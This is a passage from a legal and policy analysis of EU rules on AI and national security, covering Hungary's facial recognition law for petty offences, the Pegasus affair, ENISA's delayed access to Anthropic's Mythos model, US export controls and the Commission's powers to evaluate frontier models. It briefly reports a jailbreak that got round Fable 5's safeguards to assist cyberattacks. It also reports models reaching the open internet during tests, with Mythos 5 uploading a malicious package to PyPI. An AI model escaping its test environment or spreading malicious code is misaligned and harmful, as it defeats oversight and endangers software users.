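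Suppose an intelligence service orders an internet provider to run an AI system that flags suspicious connections. Because of the exclusion, the AI Act doesn't require anyone to show that the system is accurate or to document how it works. But the order makes a company process its customers' data, so the conditions from La Quadrature du Net apply. The state must face a serious threat, and a court or independent authority must be able to review the order. The criteria for flagging people must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory. Because some errors are inevitable, a person must re-examine each result before the authorities take action against anyone.

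Those conditions come largely from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects rights including privacy, personal data, free expression and assembly. The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, so the legislature removed one way of invoking it when it excluded national security from the AI Act. Anyone who relies on the Charter now needs another EU law that applies to the same facts, such as the ePrivacy Directive.

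If an intelligence service uses its own software on data it has collected itself, there may be no such law, in which case the person has to rely on the national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. In Glukhin v Russia (2023), the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the Convention, ruled on the case of a man fined after carrying a cardboard figure of a protester on the Moscow metro. The authorities had apparently used facial recognition to identify him from pictures on social media and later to find him in the metro. The judges found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, but such judgments usually come only years after the event.

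### Facial recognition for petty offences

On 18 March 2025, the Hungarian parliament amended three laws within 24 hours and without public consultation. The first change required the police to ban assemblies that "promote" or display homosexuality or gender reassignment, which in practice meant Pride marches. The second made taking part in a banned march a petty offence, punishable by a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about 500 euros. The third allowed facial recognition in proceedings for any petty offence. According to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*, the police could previously use it only for petty offences that could lead to detention. The amendments took effect on 15 April.

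Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues (2025), in *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, reconstructed from the legislation how Hungary's facial recognition system works. The police, who commonly film demonstrations in Hungary, take still images from the footage and send an image to the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences. The institute's system turns the face into a biometric template, a numerical description of its features, and compares it with a register drawn from identity cards, passports and driving licences, and in some cases from criminal or asylum records. The system returns the five closest matches, and a police officer decides which, if any, is the suspect.

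The register therefore contains much of the adult population, and the offence can be trivial. Simon and colleagues mention jaywalking, and Euronews (2025) cited Hungarian media reports that the police might also use the technology against littering. Euronews also reported that experts doubted whether the administration was technically able to monitor the Pride march.

### Real-time or after the event

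The AI Act's ban on certain practices had applied since 2 February 2025, six weeks before the Hungarian vote. Article 5(1)(h) prohibits the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for particular victims, such as abducted children, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes on a fixed list. Identifying people for attending a banned march fits none of these exceptions. Even when an exception applies, national law must expressly allow the use, and a court or an independent authority must normally approve it in advance.

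Whether the ban applied depended mainly on the term "real-time". If the police identify people from recordings some days later, the Act treats the system as high-risk, and ECNL's *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* noted that the rules for such systems were due to take effect only in 2026. The police could therefore have avoided the ban by waiting until after the march to identify people.

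Simon and colleagues argue that the Hungarian system counts as real-time. The Act's definition includes short delays, so the police cannot evade the ban by waiting a few minutes, and under the Commission's guidelines, a delay is significant only once the person has probably left the scene. The 2025 amendments gave the police a direct connection to the institute's system, and officers can open proceedings for a petty offence on the spot. They could therefore photograph a marcher, receive the five matches and approach the person before the march ended.

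The Hungarian government could also have argued that Article 5 does not apply to petty offences, because it covers only law enforcement and petty offences are not crimes. Simon and colleagues reply that Hungarian law places petty offence proceedings under the Law Enforcement Directive. The Court of Justice also considers the nature of an offence and the severity of its penalty, not just its name. If the name alone decided the matter, a government could avoid the ban by calling an offence minor. That would be absurd, because the ban is meant to be strictest for the least serious offences.

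Their reading of the law is convincing, but it does not prove that the police ever used the system in this way. Simon and colleagues describe parts of their account as assumptions, which they tried to confirm with a freedom of information request. According to a June 2025 open letter published by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works (2025), such requests had revealed no relevant information. Prabu and Wisniak write that Hungary "deployed" facial recognition against protesters, but the other evidence shows only that the law permitted it. Article 5 prohibits the use of a system, so without proof of use, the Commission would have to argue that the Hungarian law itself was incompatible with the limits that Article 5 places on national legislation.

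### The complaint and the Commission's response

The Commission at first sounded determined, with its spokesperson Thomas Regnier saying in March 2025 that it would not hesitate to take measures to uphold EU law, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reported that a spokesperson also said the legality of the plans depended on whether the police used real-time or retrospective identification. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, considered the case clear and said Hungary's law appeared to enable prohibited real-time surveillance. On 27 May a group of governments said in a joint declaration, published by the Government of the Netherlands (2025), that they were "highly alarmed", and specifically mentioned facial recognition.

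EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* reports that nearly 50 organisations asked the Commission to act before Budapest Pride on 28 June. The police banned the march, but the city held it as a municipal event. Estimates of attendance range from 100,000 to 300,000. In July the police said they would not take action against participants, but prosecutors later charged the mayor, Gergely Karácsony.

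On 30 September, shortly before the Pride march in the city of Pécs, ECNL, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union called on the Commission to open infringement proceedings. ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025) cites both the AI Act and the Charter. In such proceedings the Commission sends the government a formal letter and then a reasoned opinion, after which it can take the case to the Court of Justice. In urgent cases it can ask the Court for interim measures.

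The Commission apparently wrote to Hungary. In the spring of 2026, TrueQueer's *Hungary Charged Its Own Capital's Mayor for Organizing Pride* quoted the Commission as "assessing the reply provided by the Hungarian authorities", but gave no source for the quotation. There is no public sign that the Commission opened infringement proceedings under the AI Act.

The ban ended by other means. In April 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary's 2021 law on the portrayal of homosexuality, the basis for the Pride ban, violated EU law. According to Modern Ghana's *LGBTQ rights in Hungary*, it was the first time the Court had found a member state in breach of Article 2 TEU, which lists the EU's basic values. Viktor Orbán's government also lost power that spring after 16 years. Breitling (2026) reported in *Nichts deutet darauf hin, dass die Sicherheitsrisiken in diesem Jahr größer sind* that Budapest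 Pride was legal again on 27 June.

On 13 October parliament voted to remove the anti-LGBTQ+ provisions, according to Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026). A month earlier, Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LGBT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) had called the reform an important step but said the job was not finished. The facial recognition power is in a separate law and covers all petty offences, so lifting the ban on Pride does not in itself remove it. The Article 5 question would remain open for other demonstrations.

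### If Hungary had invoked national security

Prabu and Wisniak of ECNL wrote in February 2026 that Hungary had not invoked the exclusion, but that a government could easily justify such practices on grounds of national security. If Hungary had invoked it successfully, Article 5 would not have applied to the identification of the marchers, so it would not have mattered whether the police identified them in real time. The AI Act would not have required a court's approval, and the later rules for high-risk systems would not have applied either.

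The national security claim should have failed on the facts. A peaceful march does not seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures, and a threat that did would normally call for more than a 500-euro fine. The government had also given child protection as its reason, and the same power covered jaywalkers. A terrorist threat to the march would not have helped the claim either, because Article 5 has its own exception for such threats. The exception's wording, "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable", closely resembles the Court's test, but the Act uses it to permit a police measure under strict conditions.

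A more careful government would have involved its intelligence service. It might have claimed that a foreign state was financing the organisers, then had the service run the organisers' photographs through the register. Counter-intelligence is a core part of national security, so outsiders could not have rejected the claim without examining the evidence.

Vogiatzoglou's point about private companies would have helped little here, because the cameras, the institute and the register all belonged to the state, and no telecoms company had to do anything. A lawyer could still have argued that data protection law limited the reuse of the photographs, because other authorities had collected them for passports and driving licences. The Convention would have applied in any case, and the Glukhin judgment would have been a strong precedent for the marchers.

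### Who could have checked the claim

A fined marcher could have challenged the fine in a Hungarian court, which could have asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the exclusion. This route works best when the state punishes someone openly, because an organiser whom the intelligence service only watched would have had no decision to appeal.

The AI Act also relies on national regulators, but many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing them, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*. Simon and colleagues asked the AI Office to request information from the Hungarian authorities. The Office supports the national regulators, but its enforcement powers concern general-purpose models, not police cameras. This leaves infringement proceedings, in which the Commission could have demanded that Hungary justify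 its claim. Hungary could have cited Article 346 TFEU to withhold sensitive details, but it would then have risked failing to prove its case before the Court.

Courts can reject national security claims, but they may take years. Prabu and Wisniak describe BOSCO, a Spanish program that decides who receives help with electricity bills. The organisation Civio asked for its source code in 2018, and the government refused, citing national security. In 2025, the Supreme Court ordered the government to grant access. That took seven years for a program that handles electricity discounts, so a dispute over a counter-intelligence claim is unlikely to be quicker.

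The Pegasus spyware affair is a closer precedent. Pegasus can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone without the owner noticing. In July 2021 an international group of media organisations reported that Hungarian journalists were among its targets, and in November a senior member of the governing party acknowledged that the interior ministry had bought it. Hungary's data protection authority investigated and concluded in January 2022 that the surveillance it had examined was lawful and that the authorities had cited national security in accordance with Hungarian law.

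An authority with access to the files had thus checked the surveillance, but against very permissive rules. In Hungary the justice minister, rather than a judge, could authorise surveillance for national security. The European Court of Human Rights had criticised this arrangement in 2016, in Szabó and Vissy v Hungary, because a politician is not an independent check on the government.

EU institutions could do even less. The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry in 2022, but the committee could not compel ministers to testify or governments to release classified documents. The Commission considered investigating the abuses mainly a task for national authorities. In June 2023 Parliament called for a common legal definition of national security as a ground for surveillance. The Court had already defined national security in 2020, but nobody had been able to apply that definition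 to the secret files. The La Quadrature du Net judgment was also of limited use, because a security service that breaks into a phone itself imposes no duty on a telecoms company.

Poland had also bought Pegasus, and the scale of its use there became public only after a change of government. In April 2024 the new justice minister told parliament that the authorities had used it against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Hungary's new government could now likewise disclose whether the police ever ran a photograph from a Pride march through the register.

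## Mythos and ENISA: how the EU's cybersecurity agency got access to a frontier model

European authorities depend on developers abroad for access to frontier models. In 2026 the EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) waited five months for access to Anthropic's Mythos, which British officials had tested within a week of its announcement. In the disputes over phone records and facial recognition, by contrast, governments either owned the technology or could order companies on their own territory to cooperate.

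### A model for selected users

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in software better than most human experts. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*, it found thousands of zero-days, flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos could also combine several flaws into a complete attack. Farrell (2026) notes in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that it was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, designed the simulation.

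Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing that allowed only defensive use. More than forty organisations got access, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Restricting a model to selected, vetted users is called structured access. This arrangement gave the people who maintain important software some time to fix it before attackers had comparable models, but it also left Anthropic to decide who in Europe got access. At first the partners were mainly American, including government agencies and several banks, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

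The British institute was an exception. As Farrell describes, it published its test results within six days of the announcement. Two days later, the British government wrote an open letter to business leaders about the increased risk and what to do about it. The institute had no legal right to access the model and relied on Anthropic's goodwill.

EU bodies had no such access. On 6 May Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, told a European Parliament committee that her office had talked to Anthropic but had not obtained the model. Her staff had analysed it as well as they could from outside, and she expected other models to reach similar capabilities soon. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic had declined to attend, citing the short notice.

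The Commission could request access to the model but could not demand it until 2 August, when its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in May that once the Commission had those powers, it would make sure it got access if it needed it.

### An offer from OpenAI and one from Anthropic

In May OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, offered the Commission access to a new model that could find and exploit security flaws. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now worked for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission with the offer. He said the company was also contacting member states so that they could defend their institutions and utilities. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA later received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber.

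On 29 May the Commission met Anthropic in San Francisco. Over the following weekend the company told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) made the decision public on 1 June, citing people familiar with the matter.

Anthropic had only offered ENISA access. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that an ENISA official confirmed the agency did not have active access, and that the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable safeguards. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández cites a source close to the talks who said the two sides still had to agree on terms and conditions.

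According to a Financial Times report cited by heise online, it was unclear how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. To find flaws in a public authority's network, a model needs access to the authority's code and settings. If the model runs on the developer's servers, that information leaves the authority's control, and the network's weak points would be exposed to a foreign company.

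### The American order of 12 June

In early June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a less powerful relative of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce sent the company an export-control directive on national security grounds. The department did not publish the directive, but according to Anthropic it barred anyone who was not a US national from using either model, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

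The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* traces the directive to a jailbreak. Researchers had shown that carefully worded prompts could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it help with cyberattacks. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, which weakens the case for singling out these two models. More than 100 cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries asked Washington to lift the restrictions.

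Mythos 5 returned on 30 June for a small group of approved users, and Fable 5 returned to the public a day later with additional safeguards. Reports differ on who the approved users were. The German Marshall Fund mentions US government organisations and Glasswing participants, whereas Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* mentions only approved American organisations. If Techzine is right, ENISA could not have received Mythos 5 then, even with a signed agreement.

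ENISA lost nothing it was already using, but everyone in Europe who had begun to work with Fable 5 lost access without warning. A security team could have lost it halfway through repairing a network. From August the AI Act let the Commission demand access to a model in order to assess it, but the Act cannot make the US government permit an export. A developer that received such a demand while a US export order like this one was in force might have had to break either European or American law.

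The German Marshall Fund expects the episode to strengthen the case for European technology, and notes that French and German domestic intelligence services have replaced the American data-analysis firm Palantir with a European supplier. Those decisions show that governments can choose their own suppliers for national security work. But replacing Palantir does not provide an alternative to Mythos, because Palantir's software organises and searches data and is not a frontier model.

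The fund also proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over export controls on AI. It would be hard to decide who should represent Europe in the group. Trade policy is an exclusive competence of the EU, but a national government could reasonably insist on negotiating for itself if its intelligence service needed the model.

### What ENISA received in September

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that the agency had also received Mythos 5 and was testing it. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) quotes him as crediting "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. By then Project Glasswing had about 200 members, including NATO. ENISA and the other members could use the model only for defence.

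News reports often describe a three-month delay, but they count from different events. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners in June, while Techzine counts from Anthropic's offer to ENISA at about the same time. The delay is five months if counted from the first announcement in April, although that announcement was for a different version.

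It is also unclear which version Anthropic originally offered. Most reports from early June say only "Mythos". The German Marshall Fund says the EU had negotiated an agreement on Mythos 5, but ENISA's statements at the time show that no agreement was final.

According to Techzine, ENISA did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1, in September either, and by an insider's account neither did the British institute. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* describes 5.1 as a restricted version with different safeguards, and notes that neither the Commission nor Anthropic had said which configuration ENISA was testing. The configuration matters because a model that could break into the test network without safeguards may look harmless in a test if its safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests.

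ENISA got access to Mythos 5 by joining Anthropic's own programme. The Next Web presents this as one of the first examples of how the AI Act was meant to work, but that is doubtful, because Article 55, which it cites, sets duties for developers, and the power to evaluate a model belongs to the Commission. The new powers that took effect in August may have made Anthropic more willing to agree, but the Commission has not said so, and the company had made its offer two months earlier.

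### What ENISA is

The EU set up ENISA in 2004 and gave it a permanent mandate in the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. Its main office is in Athens. Like the AI Act, the Cybersecurity Act rests on Article 114 TFEU, which covers the internal market. The United Kingdom, then a member state, had argued that the EU's internal-market power did not allow it to create such an advisory agency, but the Court of Justice rejected the challenge in 2006.

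ENISA's *State of cybersecurity in the EU* describes the agency's aim, in the words of the Act, as a "high common level of cybersecurity across the Union". ENISA advises on laws and policy, trains officials, organises exercises, analyses threats, and drafts schemes for certifying secure products. It also provides the secretariat for the network of national computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs), which help organisations handle incidents. On request, ENISA can help a member state respond to an incident or investigate it afterwards.

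ENISA's management board has one representative from each member state and two from the Commission, so the national authorities that ENISA supports also supervise it. In the mid-2020s it had somewhat more than 100 staff and a regular budget of about €25 million a year, not counting money it administers for particular EU programmes.

ENISA's tasks have grown considerably. The Berlin think tank interface counted more than 300 EU legal acts between 2019 and 2024 that mention cybersecurity. Several gave ENISA more work, such as running a European vulnerability database and reporting on the state of cybersecurity every two years. Testing frontier models added to this workload.

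### The national security clauses

Article 1 of the Cybersecurity Act does not affect the member states' competences in public security, defence, national security and criminal law. This list includes public security, which the AI Act's exclusion does not. Unlike that exclusion, however, the clause does not remove any product or activity from ENISA's field of work. ENISA can therefore test Mythos even if an intelligence service uses the same model, but it has no authority over how the service uses it.

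NIS2, a directive from 2022, requires organisations in important sectors such as energy, health and transport to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. Article 2 preserves the member states' responsibility for national security and other essential functions of the state. It also excludes public bodies that work in national security, public security, defence or law enforcement. Governments may waive some duties for companies that work in these areas or serve only these bodies. Nobody has to supply information under the directive if disclosing it would harm a state's essential interests in national security, public security or defence.

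A hospital that falls under NIS2 must therefore report a serious break-in to its national authorities, and ENISA receives summaries of such reports. A defence ministry that runs the same software and is breached by the same intruder does not have to report it under the directive. If an intelligence service has been watching the intruder for months, the government can keep that to itself. As a result, ENISA is likely to know least about the areas where foreign states are most active.

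### What ENISA may do with a flaw it finds

If ENISA's testers used Mythos 5 to examine a widely used patient record program, they might find a flaw that let an outsider read or delete the records. They could report it to the manufacturer, to a CSIRT that a member state has designated under Article 12 of NIS2 to coordinate such cases, or to both. The coordinator contacts the manufacturer, helps agree on a publication date, and works with its counterparts if the flaw could seriously affect several countries. Once the flaw is public, ENISA can list it in the vulnerability database with the available fixes.

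Neither the Cybersecurity Act nor NIS2 specifies whom ENISA must tell when it discovers a flaw itself. Both are written mainly for cases where others find flaws and ENISA collects and passes on the information. The agency would presumably tell the manufacturer and the coordinators quickly, as it advises others to do. But the Cybersecurity Act obliges ENISA to keep information confidential if someone has made a reasoned request for confidentiality, and the conditions of its access to Mythos could restrict disclosure further.

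The Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital elements, has a stricter rule for manufacturers. The rule, due to apply from 11 September 2026, requires a manufacturer to send an early warning to the coordinating CSIRT and to ENISA within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. It does not cover flaws that nobody is exploiting yet, which are the kind a defender with Mythos hopes to find.

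ENISA cannot order a manufacturer to fix a flaw or a hospital to install the fix. It also cannot order an intelligence service to reveal a flaw that the service has found and wants to use in its operations. Even a warning to national authorities could create a conflict of interest, because some response teams are close to intelligence services. Spain's CCN-CERT, for example, is part of the national intelligence service. Such a team may want a flaw fixed while colleagues elsewhere in the service want to delay the fix so they can use the flaw.

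The testers might also find that the model itself is dangerous. The day before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured tests. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library where programmers download software. If ENISA observed something similar, it could tell Anthropic and the AI Office, but only the Commission could order the company to restrict the model. The Next Web notes that it is unclear what would happen after a serious finding.

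### The proposed reform

In January 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the Cybersecurity Act, and the Council of the EU passed the proposal on to the governments on 22 January. It covers ENISA, certification, and the security of supply chains for information and communication technology. ENISA would issue early alerts about threats and incidents, offer more help with managing vulnerabilities, and work with Europol and the national response teams to support companies hit by ransomware. It would also get more staff and money.

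The Commission wrote this proposal before Mythos existed. The proposal's supply-chain rules mainly concern equipment from suppliers in countries that the EU considers a risk, and would not by themselves guarantee ENISA access to an American model. As of May, Parliament and the Council had not agreed on the text. They can give ENISA more tasks, but Article 4(2) TEU would still prevent them from putting it in charge of national security.

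### ENISA's paper on frontier AI

On 7 July, while it was still waiting for access to Mythos, the agency published *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era* (ENISA, 2026), which advises authorities and companies on what to expect from such models. ENISA staff wrote the first draft in early May and then consulted the national response teams and crisis authorities. The advice is based on outside research and on what these partners and industry told the agency, not on its own tests of Mythos.

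The main worry is how quickly attackers can exploit a flaw. Defenders used to have weeks or months between a flaw's discovery and the first attack, because writing a working attack took skill and time. According to industry research cited by ENISA, attackers can now write one within 15 minutes of a flaw's publication. Even a repair can help them, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the manufacturer changed, then attack everyone who has not yet installed the update.

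Finding flaws may also become easier than fixing them. One company told ENISA it had registered about 80 flaws in the first quarter of 2025 and almost 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When it began using frontier AI tools, the number rose to about 500 a day. Somebody has to check each one, write a fix, and make sure the fix does not break anything else. ENISA says that its own capacity, like that of manufacturers and national response teams, "may need further reinforcement or reconsideration" to handle a large wave of them.

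In many organisations, a committee must approve changes to important systems, and it cannot meet in the few minutes that an automated attack might leave. ENISA thinks operators of critical services may have to let software install updates automatically, even though a faulty update could itself shut down a service. A hospital, for example, would have to decide in advance whether to accept that risk or the risk of being attacked while an update awaits approval.

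ENISA also expected models with openly downloadable weights to match Mythos within 9 to 12 months. If that is right, restricting access gives defenders a limited head start, and a defender who has to wait five months has lost about half of it. (The estimate is ENISA's from the summer, and the gap may of course turn out to be shorter or longer.)

For the EU, ENISA recommends common benchmarks for testing the cyber capabilities of advanced models. It also suggests that European authorities could use their incident reports and malware samples, with strong safeguards, to train defensive systems and to gain leverage in negotiations with suppliers. This idea is interesting because Europe has little else to offer a developer that does not need its permission. But intelligence services may hold the most valuable data, and they do not have to share it. Under the paper's legal notice, the recommendations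 create no regulatory obligations.

### The November reports

NIS2 requires ENISA to report to the European Parliament every two years on the state of cybersecurity in the EU. The agency presented its second report on 10 November 2026 and rated the threat level "substantial". Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Launches First State of EU Cybersecurity Report* describes the first report, from December 2024, which gave the same rating. The rating means that attackers may well target organisations directly or exploit recently discovered flaws, and that serious disruption of important services or EU institutions is a realistic possibility.

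The member states scored an average of 71.53 out of 100 on ENISA's cybersecurity index for 2026, which the agency developed with them. According to EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026), the index measures the maturity of a country's cybersecurity, its capabilities and its resources, and most countries had reached a mature or advanced level. The index does not count attacks or measure how many succeed, so the score does not show how safe Europe is or what share of attacks with Mythos it would stop.

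An average also hides differences between countries and sectors. Magenta (2026) reports in *ENISA* that member states still differ in how well they prepare for and respond to incidents. A separate ENISA report found that banks, electricity companies and telecoms firms do best, while health, public administration and water services have more difficulty, according to CADE's *ENISA report highlights uneven cybersecurity maturity across critical sectors under NIS2*. Attackers can use a flaw-finding model to look for a hospital or town hall that has not installed its updates, so the weakest organisations may matter more than the average.

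The November report describes criminals using AI to write more convincing phishing messages, fake audio and video, create malicious software and search for flaws faster, according to the summary in *European cyber security watchdog* (Kitson, 2026). Much of the harm still came from older methods. Politically motivated groups caused most incidents, often by flooding websites with traffic, but usually did little damage.

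These findings provide little evidence about Mythos so far. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026* (ENISA, 2026), published in September, covers activity during 2025, before Anthropic announced the model. ENISA expected new AI models to appear more often in attacks, but statistics for 2025 can't be used to test that prediction.

### Should ENISA become an AI task force?

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They warned that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new AI hacking tools and asked that ENISA be given access to the tools. In a debate on 19 May, Bart Groothuis, a Dutch liberal, called for the agency to become a "task force dedicated to AI cybersecurity". He also wanted a certification scheme for AI security tools and thought Europe had "a few months at most"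 to build its own systems. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech member of the Greens/EFA group, demanded access to Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*.

There is a good case for concentrating this work in one place. Few national authorities can test a frontier model thoroughly, and 27 of them negotiating separately with the same company would waste time and probably get worse terms. Small countries without strong intelligence services would gain most, because they could rely on ENISA's results. Countries also share many of the same flaws, since hospitals in Lisbon and Tallinn may use the same software.

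Virkkunen replied that existing and proposed laws already provided the legal framework and tools, and that the EU now had to apply them fully. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, had warned at the committee hearing on 6 May that the discussion should not be "all about Mythos". LaCasse cites an industry association's count that 21 of the 27 member states had passed laws to implement NIS2, although the deadline had been October 2024. A hospital that does not install available updates is vulnerable even to attackers without a frontier model.

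Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said at the same hearing that frontier AI was not "security's doomsday". He expected a few painful years, after which the models would help defenders more than attackers. He said ENISA's lack of access to Mythos was not an immediate disaster, because companies were already repairing flaws with less capable models.

These replies are convincing on the need for ordinary security work, but less so on access. None of the laws Virkkunen mentioned had given ENISA access to the model by May, and basic security doesn't help much against a flaw that has no update to fix it.

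Whether the task force would be sensible depends on its duties. A team that tests models, advises national authorities and drafts certification schemes would fit ENISA's present mandate. The Commission's July action plan includes a secure testing platform and a blueprint for structured access, and involves ENISA in both. The main obstacles would be a lack of staff and money. If the agency moved a large part of its small workforce to AI, its work on exercises, certification and incident reports would suffer.

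A task force that searched government networks for intruders or ordered companies to install updates would need new legislation. It would also conflict with the national security clauses, and several governments would probably resist it. The Cybersecurity Act requires ENISA to avoid duplicating what member states do. Groothuis's deadline of a few months makes the smaller version more realistic, because EU legislation normally takes much longer.

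### The case and the four tasks

Anthropic set the rules on who could use Mythos through Project Glasswing, and for 18 days in June the US Department of Commerce overrode the company. ENISA had no part in setting these rules. The EU could regulate the model's sale in Europe, but no European authority had a general right to use it for defence. The Commission acknowledges the problem in the version of the action plan that the Council of the European Union circulated, writing that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine whether such models are available.

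ENISA can now assess models, but only those that developers give it, and only in the configuration the developers choose. The Commission, unlike ENISA, has legal powers to examine a model. It would make sense to combine these powers with ENISA's knowledge of networks and software flaws, but ENISA depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access to the company's next model, so it may be reluctant to help the Commission act against Anthropic.

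ENISA is better placed to warn others, because it already works with every national response team. Some warnings did not require access to the model. The Dutch, Irish and Belgian cybersecurity authorities had published or circulated advice on frontier AI before ENISA could test Mythos, and so had CERT-EU, which protects the EU institutions' networks. But without the model, they could not look for a particular flaw in a particular program and tell its users before somebody attacked them.

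If an attacker found the flaw first, the affected member state would be mainly responsible for the response. ENISA could help if that state asked, and could inform the other member states through the networks it supports.

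## The Commission's powers over frontier models and its July 2026 action plan

ENISA could test Mythos only after reaching an agreement with Anthropic. The European Commission no longer needs a developer's agreement, because since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has allowed it to demand access to a frontier model and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission has this power even though the Act excludes military and national security uses.

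### How security risks come under the Act

The AI Act regulates the risks of frontier models that companies sell in Europe. If criminals could use a model to break into hospitals, for example, its developer has to assess and reduce that risk, and the Commission can check whether it has done enough. The Act does not apply when a government uses the same model for national security, such as when an intelligence service breaks into a foreign ministry's network.

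The legal basis for this is the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public security. Because foreseeable effects are enough, the Commission does not have to wait for actual harm, such as an attack on a hospital, before it acts.

Many of these dangers also threaten national security. A model might, for example, help a foreign state shut down a power grid. The model's developer still has to deal with that risk, because a blackout also endangers public security. The government concerned could hardly object to the Commission's involvement, since the Commission would be giving orders only to the company. If the Commission asked what the government's intelligence service knew about the model, the government could object, and Article 346 TFEU would probably allow it to refuse to answer.

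The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as posing systemic risk. Under Article 55, developers of such models must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect their models against theft and tampering.

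A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* lists the four systemic risks that developers must always consider: biological and similar attacks, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. Developers that sign the code agree to have qualified outsiders test their models and to send the results to the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. A developer that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that it does.

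No EU authority has to approve a model before its release. *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that advanced models "must be evaluated" before they reach the market, but the duty to evaluate them falls on the developer. The European Commission supervises how developers do this and can intervene if they do it badly.

### What the Commission can demand

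Only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. A national regulator worried about a model can ask the Commission to act, but it cannot fine the developer under those rules.

If the Commission suspected that a new model could break into hospital networks without expert help, it would normally begin by asking the developer for documents, such as test results. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. If the evaluation raises serious and well-founded concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, for instance by offering the hacking functions only to vetted users. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

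The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can impose a fine if the developer breaches its duties, gives misleading answers, denies access or ignores a required measure.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedural details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can ask for access to the source code, the servers that run the model, and the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour). It can demand all the access that the developer's own employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously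 hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off any logging that would show what the testers are doing.

ENISA can test Mythos only in the configuration Anthropic provides. Under these rules, however, the Commission could demand a version of a model without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, on the grounds that they hinder an evaluation of its capabilities. The Commission would then have to guard that version, because anyone who stole the weights could use the model without restrictions. The regulation therefore requires outside experts to maintain security protocols and keep what they learn confidential.

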